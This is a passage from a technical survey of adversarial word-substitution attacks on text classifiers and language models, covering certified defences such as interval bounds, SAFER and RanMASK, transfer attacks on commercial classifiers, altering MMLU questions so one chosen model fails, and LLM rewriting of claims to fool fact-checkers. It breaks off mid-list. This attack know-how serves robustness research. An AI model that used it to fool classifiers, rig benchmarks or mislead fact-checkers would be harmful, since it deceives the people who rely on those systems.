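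Readers gave low ratings for meaning even where the label stayed the same. The best score, 2.67, is between "somehow" and "almost" preserved. Readers reported new grammar errors in 40.6% of the altered texts, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%, which is another sign that the tool misses many errors.

These averages may not match each attack's usual output, because Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately balanced the sample between lightly and heavily altered texts.

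### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so some researchers now use a language model instead. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to rate whether two inputs have the same meaning. To check its ratings, two people rated 150 of the same examples under the same instructions.

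The paper measures agreement with *Cohen's kappa*,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of examples on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The judge scored 0.68 with one person and 0.64 with the other, while the two people scored 0.63 with each other. The model therefore agreed with the people about as well as they agreed among themselves.

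With a kappa of 0.63, two raters who each call half of the examples equivalent would still disagree on almost one in five. The judge was also one of the models under attack. The researchers checked whether it favoured its own outputs when rating hallucinations, which are answers that contain false or unsupported claims, and found that it agreed with people about as well on its own outputs as on another model's. That check didn't cover the ratings of meaning.

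### How much of the measured fragility is real

Hauser and colleagues conclude that BERT is much more robust than attack papers suggest, because most successful attacks change the text's meaning or make it meaningless. Success rates fall sharply under stricter thresholds, which supports their conclusion. Chiang and Lee add that such texts aren't reasonable inputs, so they are unsuitable for measuring a model's weaknesses.

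One reply is that valid examples remain, since even the strict version of TextFooler succeeded on 5% to 15% of the texts. There are probably more valid examples than this suggests, because thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 also reject many replacements that readers accept, as Hauser and colleagues note while otherwise sharing the criticism.

Another reply is that the label is what matters when someone uses a classifier. If a clumsily worded review is still clearly negative and the classifier labels it positive, the classifier has made a mistake.

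The results for TextFooler depend heavily on this choice. Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of its successful attacks are valid, while about 86% are valid according to the labels Dyrmishi and colleagues collected. TextFooler's success rate on short film reviews is 86.6%. If 86% of those successes are valid, the rate falls to about 74%, compared with 10.6% under the strict thresholds. The 74% is rough because the studies used different texts and models, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

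How well the altered text must read depends on what the attacker wants. A phishing email has to convince its reader, so strange wording can ruin it even if it gets past a filter. Strange wording matters less when someone shares pirated documents, because the readers know the text has been altered and don't mind as long as they can understand it.

The label human readers give a text is a better standard than their ratings of its meaning for judging whether a classifier made an error. Ratings of meaning are more useful for checking the claim that an attack replaces words with synonyms, and most of these attacks fail that check. BAE and CLARE do badly on both standards, so their success rates make the models they attack look weaker than they are.

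### Weighing the input against the output

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed a criterion that doesn't require the meaning to survive completely. They studied machine translation, where an output can be partly wrong. An attack succeeds if it destroys more of the meaning in the output than in the input:

$$s_{\text{src}} + d_{\text{tgt}} > 1 .$$

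Here $s_{\text{src}}$ is the similarity between the original and altered inputs, from 0 to 1, and $d_{\text{tgt}}$ is the relative drop in translation quality. For example, if similarity to a correct translation falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the relative drop is 0.25, and the attack succeeds only if the input similarity is above 0.75.

Michel and colleagues replaced three words per sentence in French texts and measured similarity with chrF, a score based on shared runs of characters. The results for an LSTM translating into English were:

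| Allowed replacements | Input similarity | Relative drop in output | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| The ten nearest neighbours | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| Misspellings of the original word | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

On average, replacing words with their neighbours in the translation model's own word vectors damaged the input more than the translation. Only misspellings damaged the translation more. The vectors had not been adjusted to separate antonyms, and chrF, the character-based score used to measure damage, naturally favours misspellings. Still, chrF matched human ratings of the French inputs better than two other automatic scores did, with a correlation of 0.59.

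The criterion is less informative for classifiers. A label is either right or wrong, so $d_{\text{tgt}}$ is 1 whenever the attack flips a correct label, and any input similarity above 0 is enough for the attack to count as successful. Michel and colleagues therefore say the success threshold needs to change for classification. Raising it to 1.8, for example, would require an input similarity above 0.8, the same kind of minimum that attacks already use.

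### Whether validity falls with each step

Dyrmishi and colleagues came closest to measuring this. Readers found texts with more changed words less clear, less faithful to the original and more suspicious. But there was no significant linear relationship between the number of changed words and whether readers chose the correct label.

Extra substitutions may still change the label, because the test pooled nine attacks. An attack that changes few words can still choose ones that reverse the meaning. Including such attacks could hide a pattern within each of the others, where the label survives less often as more words change.

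Michel and colleagues had people rate equal numbers of French sentences with one, two and three replacements. They published how well automatic scores matched the ratings for each number of replacements, but not the average ratings. The steep decline that Hauser and colleagues calculated follows from the assumption of independence.

None of these studies had readers judge the same text after each substitution. Comparing different texts with different numbers of changes is less reliable, because an attack usually stops when the label flips. Texts with five changes are therefore mostly ones that were harder to make the classifier mislabel, and they may also differ from the others in length or in how clear their verdict is.

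## Defences and guarantees over many substitutions at once

A defence has to withstand every valid combination of substitutions, because an attacker needs only one that works, and a long text has far too many combinations to test. Some defences therefore account for all the combinations together, and a few can prove that none of them changes the label. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which such a proof succeeds.

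### Why training on altered texts falls short

The simplest defence is *data augmentation*, which adds altered copies of the training texts and gives them the original labels. Jia and colleagues added four copies of each IMDB review, choosing every word at random from its substitution set. This raised a convolutional network's accuracy under the genetic attack from 7.9% to 35.2%. Accuracy under attack didn't get very high even when they added up to 64 copies per review.

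Random copies seldom contain the combination an attacker would look for. If each word has nine options, including itself, a particular combination of three replacements appears in one copy out of 729, and one of ten replacements in one copy out of 3.5 billion. A network can learn something from similar combinations, but the augmented network still made errors that appeared only when many words were changed.

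Augmentation works better on short texts. On SNLI, it raised a simple network's accuracy under attack from 40.5% to 68.5%. Training against all combinations of substitutions at once raised it to 75.0%.

*Adversarial training* runs an attack on the model and trains the model on the altered texts the attack finds, rather than on randomly altered ones. Ideally this happens at every training step, but Jia and colleagues considered that too slow for text. In *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019) instead used the WordNet-based attack PWWS to produce altered texts equal to 10% of the training set, then retrained the models. On IMDB, BERT's accuracy under PWWS rose from 40.7% to 52.2%, but a convolutional network's rose only from 4.4% to 5.3%. They suspect they had too few altered texts.

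Even a good search can miss the text with the highest loss. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) point out in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* that the loss on the text a search finds is therefore only a lower bound on the highest loss. An upper bound is safer because, if it is low enough, no combination of substitutions can change the label.

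### Interval bound propagation

*Interval bound propagation* computes such an upper bound. For each word, it takes the vectors of all the words in the substitution set and finds the smallest and largest value of every coordinate. These ranges form a box that contains all the vectors. The method then computes the range of every number in the network's first layer, uses those ranges to compute the ranges in the second layer, and continues to the output.

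The rule for most layers is short. Suppose a layer computes $a^\top x + b$, and the ranges of its inputs have midpoints $c$ and half-widths $r$. The output then lies in

$$\left[\,a^\top c + b - |a|^\top r,\;\; a^\top c + b + |a|^\top r\,\right].$$

An activation function that never decreases is even easier, because it can be applied to the two ends of the range.

A made-up classifier for two-word reviews shows the whole calculation. Each word has a vector of two numbers, the first counting as evidence for "negative" and the second for "positive". "Terrible" is (4, 1), and its only substitute, "horrific", is (2, 0). "Film" is (1, 1), and its only substitute, "movie", is (1, 0). The classifier adds the two words' vectors and subtracts the second total from the first to get the margin for "negative".

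| Text | First total | Second total | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| terrible film | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| horrific film | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| terrible movie | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| horrific movie | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Range from the boxes | 3 to 5 | 0 to 2 | 1 to 5 |

The whole range is above 0, which proves the label is "negative" for all four texts. For a text of 33 words with eight alternatives each, the same method would need one box per word and one pass through the network instead of $10^{31}$ tests.

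The range is wider than necessary, since the real margins run only from 2 to 4. The bound reaches 1 by combining the first number of "horrific" with the second number of "terrible", although no word has both. This looseness can make a proof fail. If the classifier subtracted twice the second total, the real margins would be 1, 1, 3 and 3, but the range from the boxes would start at −1. The classifier would be right on all four texts, but the method couldn't prove it.

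Jia and colleagues dealt with this by training the network to have tight bounds. They minimized

$$(1-\kappa)\, f + \kappa\, u,$$

where $f$ is the ordinary loss, $u$ the upper bound on the worst loss and $\kappa$ a weight between 0 and 1. The boxes started at zero size and grew to full size during training. Starting with full-sized boxes cost the convolutional network 5 percentage points of certified accuracy. The network also learned its own transformation of the word vectors, so that it could arrange each substitution set to fill its box more closely. Without that step, certified accuracy never rose above 52.2%.

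The table gives their results for IMDB. The first figure is accuracy under the genetic attack and the second is certified accuracy. The "word average" network ignores word order.

| Training | Word average | Convolutional network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.6% / 0.8% | 7.9% / 0.1% | 6.9% / 0.0% |
| Data augmentation | 34.6% / 3.5% | 35.2% / 0.3% | 33.0% / 0.0% |
| Interval bounds | 70.5% / 68.9% | 75.0% / 74.2% | 64.7% / 63.0% |

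A network's true accuracy against all combinations lies between its two figures. These are only 0.8 percentage points apart for the convolutional network trained on interval bounds, but the augmented network's true accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%.

Training with the bounds lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. The network got only 86% of its training reviews right, so the bounds seem to have kept it from fitting the data, and making it larger didn't help. Training also took two to four times as long as usual. Once the network was trained, the proofs for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took over 3 hours on the same reviews.

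### How looseness grows

Each layer takes in ranges that are already too wide and usually widens them further, so long computations give loose bounds. An LSTM processes a 200-word review in 200 successive updates. If each update overstated the width of the range by 2%, the final range would be about 52 times too wide. LSTMs also multiply uncertain numbers together, and the bound has to allow for the worst pairing of their values.

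This probably explains why the LSTM had the lowest certified accuracy in the table. *STR-Cert* (2024) reports a similar problem in models that read text in images. Precision fell as the text got longer in models that used an LSTM to output characters one at a time, but not in a transformer that output all characters in parallel.

Although large transformers produce their output in parallel, they are still hard to certify because they have many layers. Wang and colleagues left BERT out of their tests of interval bounds for this reason. The later methods that do cover BERT treat it as a black box and don't analyse its layers.

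### Voting over random synonyms

*Randomized smoothing* classifies many random variations of the input and outputs the most common label. If the original text and the attacker's version produce nearly the same variations, each label must also appear nearly as often for one as for the other.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes the variations by replacing every word with a random member of its *sampling set*, which normally has 100 words. If the sampling sets of "terrible" and "horrific" share 98 words, their random replacements can be paired so that they match 98% of the time. In those cases, the classifier receives the same word whichever of the two the text contained.

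If the attacker changes several words, and the sets for the $i$-th change share a fraction $q_i$ of their words, the two whole texts can match with probability $\prod_i q_i$. No label's share of the vote can therefore change by more than $1 - \prod_i q_i$. In the worst case the correct label loses that much and its closest rival gains as much, so the label is safe if

$$p_{\text{first}} - p_{\text{second}} > 2\Bigl(1 - \prod_i q_i\Bigr),$$

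where the two shares come from the vote on the original text. For example, a vote of 80% to 20% is a lead of 60 points, so the product must stay above 0.7. With an overlap of 98% per word, the vote tolerates 17 changed words. With an overlap of 90%, it tolerates only three.

Ye and colleagues allow the attacker to change every word in a review. Their method, SAFER, can still give a guarantee because many words don't weaken it. A word without synonyms can't change, and some words have the same sampling set as their synonyms, so swapping them doesn't affect the guarantee. To build these sets, SAFER follows chains of synonyms from each word as far as they go and keeps the 100 words closest to it. If the chains reach fewer than 100 words, it keeps them all, so every word in the group has the same sampling set.

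The size of the sampling sets involves a compromise, as the results for a convolutional network on IMDB show:

| Largest sampling set | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 words | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 1,000 words | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Small sets of substitute words overlap too little to support a strong guarantee. Very large sets overlap almost completely, but they contain so many unsuitable words that the classifier can no longer classify the reviews accurately.

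With the same synonyms, the interval method of Jia and colleagues reached 79.7%, so the vote was only slightly better on this network. On Amazon reviews, the vote certified 24.9% and the interval method 14.0%. The vote's larger advantage is that it works with any classifier. With BERT, SAFER's certified accuracy on IMDB was 87.4%. That guarantee holds only against attackers who use the same synonym table, and it has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on random samples.

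### Voting over masked texts

A defender seldom knows which synonyms an attacker will use. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, avoid needing to know this by masking words at random instead of replacing them. Their method, RanMASK, classifies many masked copies of the text and takes a vote. If a copy masks every word the attacker changed, it is identical to a masked copy of the original, so the attacker can't affect how it is classified.

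For a text of $h$ words, of which $k$ stay visible, the share of copies that show at least one of $d$ changed words is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{h}{k}.$$

In the worst case, all of these copies switch from the correct label to another. The correct label still wins if its share of the original vote was more than $0.5 + \Delta$.

Zeng and colleagues use a more lenient test because some of the affected copies already voted for a wrong label, so the attacker can't take those votes from the correct label. They subtract $\beta\Delta$ instead of $\Delta$, where $\beta$ is the share of the affected copies that originally voted correctly, and they estimate $\beta$ by the correct label's share of the whole vote. The table applies both tests to a text of 38 words, about the average for AG News, with four words left visible.

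| Words changed | Copies with no changed word visible | Votes needed, worst case | Votes needed, lenient test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 60.5% | 55.9% |
| 2 | 79.8% | 70.2% | 62.7% |
| 3 | 70.9% | 79.1% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 62.8% | 87.2% | 79.6% |
| 5 | 55.4% | 94.6% | 90.2% |
| 6 | 48.7% | impossible | impossible |

The lenient test isn't a full guarantee. Its estimate of $\beta$ is reasonable for changes at random positions, but attackers choose the words that matter most. If a review is positive mainly because of the word "love", the model correctly classifies nearly all the copies that show "love", so $\beta$ for that word is close to 1. Only the worst-case column is reliable against an attacker who targets such words.

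The paper reports certifying more than half of the texts against any change to five words on AG News, and to two words on SST2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. Both figures appear to be one too high, because the published pseudocode raises the number of changed words until the test fails and then returns the number that failed. The corrected medians would be four words and one word. The same error would explain why the paper reports a median of one word on SST2 at 20% masking. A changed word is visible in about 80% of the masked copies, so even a unanimous vote would leave only 20% of the votes beyond the attacker's reach, too few to guarantee the result.

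A later rerun fits this explanation. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) tested RanMASK on AG News and got a median of two words with 93.9% accuracy on unaltered texts, whereas Zeng and colleagues had reported three at the same accuracy. *MaskPure* (2024), a variant of RanMASK, reports a median of one word with only 10% of the words masked, which is impossible for the same reason.

Against real attacks, RanMASK raised the AG News accuracy of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, from 15.8% to 55.1% under TextFooler. The best adversarial training or augmentation method in the same test reached 24.6%. Some of RanMASK's advantage comes from hiding information from the attacker. Averaging the copies' scores instead of counting their votes lowered accuracy to 42.7%, probably because a single substitution often leaves the vote unchanged, so a greedy attacker can't tell which substitutions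 help. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) found that a randomly masked model did best with a single copy and grew more vulnerable as the number of copies increased, and concluded that much of the apparent robustness came from confusing the attack. The proofs avoid this problem because they don't depend on how an attack searches.

Masking works better for classifying news topics than for classifying sentiment. The remaining words in a news item usually still reveal the topic, so accuracy on AG News was 91.1% even with 90% of the words masked. The same masking reduced accuracy on SST2 to 49.6%, no better than guessing, because the few words that express the sentiment were mostly masked. A certificate that covers any one-word change also covers changes that reverse the meaning, so it can guarantee that a classifier wrongly keeps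 the label "positive" when "dreadful" replaces "wonderful".

### When the attacker can also insert words

Inserting a single word is enough to void a guarantee that covers only substitutions. Huang and colleagues therefore delete random words instead of masking them, so their guarantee covers insertions and deletions too. If the method deletes each word with probability $p$, it removes all of $r$ changed words with probability $p^r$. The label is safe as long as

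$$p^r \geq 1 - \frac{p_{\text{first}} - p_{\text{second}}}{2}.$$

This is the same condition as SAFER's, with $p$ in place of the overlap between sampling sets. With 90% of the words deleted and a vote of 95% to 5%, the guarantee covers five edits of any kind.

The deletion method's median guarantee was two edits on both AG News and IMDB, six on a set of spam emails, and eight on SatNews, a set of satirical and genuine news articles that average 385 words. RanMASK's medians were equal or one lower, but they covered only substitutions. A wider guarantee didn't always mean better results under attack. On AG News, the deletion method had 67.9% accuracy under CLARE, an attack that can insert words, while RanMASK had 77.3%. However, CLARE made about twice as many queries against the deletion method, because that method ran faster and each attack had the same time limit.

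### Giving synonyms the same code

Wang and colleagues' Synonym Encoding Method removes the differences between synonyms before the classifier sees them. It gives each group of similar words one code, so if "film" and "movie" share a code, replacing one with the other has no effect at all. The method assigns the codes as follows:

1. Go through the vocabulary from the most to the least frequent word, skipping words that already have a code.
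2. Look up the word's ten nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in the counter-fitted space. If any of them has a code, copy the code of the closest one. Otherwise, use the word itself as a new code.
3. Give the same code to all of the word's neighbours that don't have one yet.

The codes can spread from neighbour to neighbour. Suppose that only adjacent words count as neighbours in the earlier chain from "terrible" through "shocking" and "startling" to "striking". If the method visits "terrible" first, it creates the code "terrible" and also assigns it to "shocking". If it visits "startling" next, it gives "startling" the same code as "shocking" and then assigns that code to "striking". All four words now share one code, so the classifier cannot distinguish "terrible", a harsh criticism, from "striking", a compliment.

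Visiting "striking" second would prevent this. It has no neighbour with a code yet, so it gets a new code, which "startling" then shares. The chain splits in the middle, and an attacker can still change the code by replacing "shocking" with "startling".

The method never overwrites a code, so it doesn't have to merge everything that synonyms connect, such as the group of 19,122 words that includes both "good" and "terrible". But the distance limit applies to each link, not to the whole group. Wang and colleagues tried limits from 0 to 1.2. Accuracy under attack was highest at 0.5 and then fell, which they attribute to semantic drift. Visiting the words in random order gave much weaker protection than visiting the most frequent ones first.

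The table compares the defences on IMDB. The first figure is accuracy on unaltered reviews and the second is accuracy under PWWS.

| Defence | Convolutional network | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% / 4.4% | 87.3% / 2.2% | 92.3% / 40.7% |
| Adversarial training | 89.1% / 5.3% | 89.6% / 3.6% | 92.5% / 52.2% |
| Interval bounds | 78.6% / 72.5% | 79.5% / 70.0% | – |
| Synonym encoding | 86.8% / 71.1% | 86.8% / 77.3% | 89.5% / 89.3% |

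Synonym encoding protected the classifiers about as well as interval bounds or better, and reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews much less. But the test favoured it, because Wang and colleagues drew the synonyms for all methods from the same counter-fitted vectors they used to assign the codes. An attacker who took substitutes from another source, such as BERT's predictions, would more often find words with different codes.

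Merging words also discards distinctions that might matter. To test how much they matter, Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the words in AG News texts with arbitrary ones, and a network's accuracy fell by only 2.4%. This suggests that classifying news by topic can tolerate some lost distinctions, but a sentiment classifier may depend on a single adjective.

### Proofs that count the edits

Zhang and colleagues let the defender specify exactly which edits to cover and how many of each. A specification is a list

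$$S = \{(T_1, \delta_1), \dots, (T_n, \delta_n)\},$$

where each $T_i$ is a kind of edit and $\delta_i$ is the most times it can apply. One specification allows up to two deletions of common words such as "the", two duplications of a word, and two synonym substitutions.

The edits must apply to separate parts of the original text, so $\delta_i$ counts positions, not steps at one position. If "nice" can become "enjoyable" or "pleasant", allowing two substitutions in "This is nice!" gives the same results as allowing one. A specification can describe replacing a word and then replacing its replacement only if the defender adds the words reachable in the second step to the first step's list.

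The training method, A3T, searches for the worst insertions and deletions and uses interval bounds for the substitutions. To cover two substitutions, it doubles the distance between the original and each text with one substitution. The text with both substitutions lies halfway between the two doubled points, so a box around those points contains it. The box also contains many points that match no allowed text, and the bounds become looser as $\delta_i$, the number of substitutions allowed, grows.

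A computer can test every text that a small specification allows. In one case, four deletions and two substitutions in a 56-word text produced at most 68,002 versions. Zhang and colleagues could therefore measure true robustness instead of estimating it. The table shows a small network's accuracy on SST2 with up to two deletions, two duplications and two substitutions.

| Training | Unaltered texts | Under the HotFlip attack | Correct on every version |
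|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.4% | 54.8% | 42.4% |
| Random altered copies | 81.0% | 56.1% | 46.2% |
| Copies found by HotFlip | 81.2% | 69.0% | 51.0% |
| A3T | 77.7% | 69.8% | 59.8% |

Models trained on altered texts generated by HotFlip are almost as accurate under attack as models trained with A3T, but nearly 9 percentage points less accurate when every altered version of each text is tested. A model trained on the results of an attack can learn to resist that attack and still misclassify other altered texts.

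A3T can't handle recurrent networks such as LSTMs. In 2021, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni introduced ARC, which *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes as certifying recurrent networks against the same kind of programmed edits.

### Why one-step proofs don't cover two steps

Jia and colleagues could prove results about all combinations because they fixed each substitution set from the original text, but this means the proofs cover only words in those sets. In the two-word example, suppose "ghastly" has the vector (0, 1) and is a neighbour of "horrific" but not of "terrible". An attacker who replaces "terrible" with "horrific" and then "horrific" with "ghastly" produces "ghastly film", which has a margin of −1, so the classifier gets it wrong. The proof for "terrible film" is still correct, but it doesn't cover "ghastly film" because "ghastly" isn't in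 the substitution set of "terrible".

A second proof starting from "horrific film" could cover the next step. But a defender would need a separate proof for every text the first step can reach, which brings back the exponential number of combinations.

The other option is to use larger substitution sets. If every word has eight neighbours, two steps can reach up to 72 other words. The boxes grow to contain them all, so fewer proofs succeed. Many of the added words also don't mean the same as the original, and the classifier shouldn't be forced to keep its label for those words.

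Some of the other defences do cover repeated substitution in certain cases:

| Defence | Substitutions at different positions | Repeated substitution at one position |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Any number, from fixed sets | Only if the final word is in the original word's set |
| SAFER | Any number, if the sampling sets overlap enough | As above, or any number of steps within a group of fewer than 100 connected words |
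| RanMASK and random deletion | A few words | Any number of steps, which count as one changed word |
| Synonym encoding | Any number, if each new word has the original word's code | Any number of steps, on the same condition |
| Edit-count specifications | Up to the stated number | Only if the final word is on the original word's list |

Ye and colleagues state SAFER's guarantee only for direct synonyms. The wider protection for small groups follows from how they build the sampling sets, because words with identical sets must produce identical votes.

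Covering long chains isn't always desirable, because RanMASK may also certify the label "negative" for a review in which "striking" has replaced "terrible".

### Applying the methods to language models

All the certified figures above come from classifiers no newer than RoBERTa, a 2019 model. Voting methods can in principle work with any model, since they use only its answers, but they have to call it many times. RanMASK used 1,000 masked copies to classify a text and 5,000 to certify it. It also trained its classifier on masked texts, and a language model given only a prompt might struggle to classify a text with nine in ten words missing.

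More recent work has extended these methods to other tasks. *RobustMask* (2025) uses random masking and votes to protect text-ranking models, which sort documents by how well they match a query. For large language models, *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2023 method that randomly deletes parts of a prompt to certify a detector of harmful requests. The method can give guarantees against very long additions to the end of a prompt, but its certified accuracy depends closely on how well the detector works on unaltered prompts. Those guarantees cover added text, so they don't show how well a language model would withstand a long series of substitutions.

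## Language models as targets and as rewriters

People now prompt large language models to classify text, which makes the models targets for these attacks. Attackers can also use them to write the altered text. A model that rewrites a whole sentence doesn't need a list of synonyms, so most limits on individual words don't apply.

### What changes when the target answers in text

A chat model asked "Is this review positive or negative?" outputs words instead of confidence scores, and a program has to turn those words into a label. An attacker who reaches the model through a company's service often sees only the answer and so needs a label-only attack.

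Researchers who run a model on their own computers can recover a kind of score. Before the model writes anything, it computes a raw score for every *token*, a word or piece of a word that could come next. For a multiple-choice question, the researchers take the raw scores $z_A$ to $z_D$ of the four answer letters and compute

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}+e^{z_C}+e^{z_D}}.$$

The four results add up to 1, so a step-by-step attack can use them like a classifier's confidence. But they leave out the probability of everything else the model might write. If "A" has a 6% chance of coming next, each other letter has 2%, and all other tokens together have 88%, the formula gives "A" a confidence of 50%, even though the model would most likely not have answered with a letter.

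A model's answers can also vary between runs, because many services choose each token partly at random. If a model gets a text wrong with probability $p$ each time, the chance of at least one wrong answer in $n$ independent tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a language model's answers vary randomly and it gets the unaltered text wrong 2% of the time, ten independent tries will produce at least one error 18% of the time. With an error rate of 5%, that rises to 40%. An attack that tries ten altered texts and counts any wrong answer as a success could therefore seem to work even if its changes had no effect. A fair test would also send the unaltered text ten times, or switch off the randomness.

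A prompt contains both the instruction and the text to classify, and a word substitution affects them differently. Replacing "positive" with "favourable" in a review slightly changes the evidence. The same replacement in the instruction may lead the model to answer "favourable", which a program that looks for the word "positive" would count as an error.

Researchers also study changes of wording that defeat a model's refusals, but the aim there is a harmful answer instead of a wrong label.

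### Attacks built on older classifiers

The transfer attack *SEP-Attack* uses four older classifiers as surrogates for a language model. To guide the search, it combines the classifiers' margins into one score,

$$\delta(x) = \sum_{n} w_n \Bigl( M_n(x,y) - \max_{y' \neq y} M_n(x,y') \Bigr),$$

where $M_n(x,y)$ is classifier $n$'s confidence in the correct label $y$ and $w_n$ is its weight. The attacker can't know which classifier most resembles the target, so the attack runs with four sets of weights, chosen to differ from one another.

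For each set of weights, the attack makes up to about ten rounds of changes, and each round starts from the text that the last one left:

1. It orders the words by importance, measured by deleting each one.
2. It goes down the list and replaces each word with the synonym that lowers $\delta$ most, until the text is 0.2 away from the original on the attack's distance measure.
3. It restores original words, each time choosing the one whose return leaves $\delta$ lowest, until the distance is at most 0.15.

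Exceeding the limit and then coming back to it lets the attack drop words that looked important at first but turned out to contribute little. The attack takes every synonym from the original word's set, so ten rounds can't produce a chain like the one from "terrible" to "striking".

The attack then selects ten texts to send. It prefers those that still fool the classifiers after another small change of wording, on the theory that a text that only just fools them won't fool a different model. This step hardly matters. Without it, success against BERT on AG News was 58.4% instead of 58.8%. (The same comparison on Yelp shows a jump from 92.7% to 99.1%, but the main results give 93.0% for that attack. The 99.1% is the figure for IMDB, so it is probably a copying error.)

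The tests used the language models Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion), and GPT-3.5. The accuracy after the attack is an estimate from the other two figures, since the success rate counts only texts that the model classified correctly at first.

| Target | AG News: accuracy before | AG News: success rate | AG News: accuracy after | Yelp: accuracy before | Yelp: success rate | Yelp: accuracy after |
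|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 81.6% | 38.7% | about 50% | 94.2% | 65.0% | about 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 75.0% | 41.6% | about 44% | 93.6% | 72.9% | about 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.4% | 32.3% | about 56% | 95.0% | 64.4% | about 34% |

The attack fooled BERT more often than it fooled much larger models on both datasets, but two of the four classifiers it used were close relatives of BERT. It still worked on the larger models some of the time, which suggests that old and new models share some weaknesses.

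It also worked on commercial text classifiers. On 100 Yelp reviews, it succeeded 64.1% of the time against Alibaba Cloud's service and 75.3% against Google Cloud's. The best attacks that searched by querying the services directly used 100 queries per review instead of ten, and succeeded 59.8% of the time against Alibaba's service and 37.1% against Google's.

These results give little information about whether the altered texts keep their original meaning. *SEP-Attack* measures performance by success rate alone and doesn't report how many words were changed in the successful texts. If its distance limit of 0.15 refers to the share of changed words, it would allow 30 changes in a 200-word review, enough to remove much of the original opinion.

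### Changing exam questions so that one model fails

Companies compare language models by their scores on standard tests, so an altered test could favour one model over another. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) tried to make one model fail while others kept their scores. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The attacks could change the question and the instruction but not the answer options. Each model had to answer with a single token, chosen without randomness.

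BAE is an attack that takes new words from a masked language model. The table shows the models' accuracy on questions that BAE altered to fool one of the models.

| Model under attack | Mistral 7B | Qwen2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 74% | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 47% | 68% | 64% |
| Qwen2 7B | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 69% | 53% |

The altered questions lowered every model's score, and the target's most. Qwen2 went from 5 percentage points ahead of Llama to 8 behind. Dubrovsky and colleagues write that the gaps between the target's loss and the others' rarely exceeded 5 points, but their table shows gaps of 6 to 14 points for BAE and 7 to 11 for an attack that misspells words.

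They then added a rule that accepts an altered question only if the target gets it wrong and the other two models get it right. With Mistral as the target, BAE lowered its accuracy from 59% to 46%, while Qwen2 stayed at 74% and Llama rose from 69% to 71%. But the search rejected altered questions that either of those two models got wrong, so their steady scores don't show that the questions are harmless to other models. A model not used in the search would be a better test.

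Some of the other results are unreliable. Several scores under the new rule come from college chemistry questions alone, but most of the published changes were calculated against accuracy on all 285 questions. Qwen2's accuracy after the ordinary BAE attack is 52% in one table and 69% in another. The 69% matches Qwen2's score when Llama was the target, so it may have come from the wrong row.

In a comparison of model sizes, BAE lowered the accuracy of an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model from 69% to 52%, while smaller versions lost much less. Dubrovsky and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to some changes. However, the attack always targeted the largest model in this comparison. When it targeted the 3-billion-parameter version instead, that model also lost 17 points.

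It's unclear how many of the altered questions still had the same right answer. The study reports accuracy but not the share of words changed, and BAE had already done badly with human readers. Exam questions are probably even more fragile, because changing a technical term can make a different option correct.

The attack sometimes changed words outside the question. In one case, it replaced "Answer:" at the end of the prompt with "note". Any response without a valid letter counted as wrong, so part of the lost accuracy may come from models no longer answering in the expected form.

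All the language models in these two studies came out in 2024 or earlier. No one seems to have published substitution attacks on models released in 2026, so these figures can't show how well the current leading models would do.

### Rewriting whole sentences

Dubrovsky and colleagues also tried paraphrases. A separate language model wrote several versions of each question, and a program scored them by whether the target failed and the other models' answers stayed the same. The paraphrases lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 81% to 75%, and to 71% after three rounds of training the paraphrasing model to prefer high-scoring versions. Requiring the other models' answers to stay the same had served as a rough check on meaning, and when the researchers relaxed this requirement, the paraphrases often lost the meaning of the original questions.

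A paraphrase can reorder clauses or merge sentences, so its words no longer match the original's one by one. Without that match, there is no substitution set, no pair of words whose vectors a program could compare, and no fixed position that could change twice. The only checks left are those that compare whole texts, which were already the weakest checks on word substitutions.

Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, used this freedom to attack automated fact-checkers. Each fact-checker takes a political claim, searches for evidence and decides whether the claim is true or false. The attacker knows the right verdict, sees only the fact-checker's verdict and has ten queries per claim. Each round works as follows:

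1. A language model rewrites the original claim according to its current instructions.
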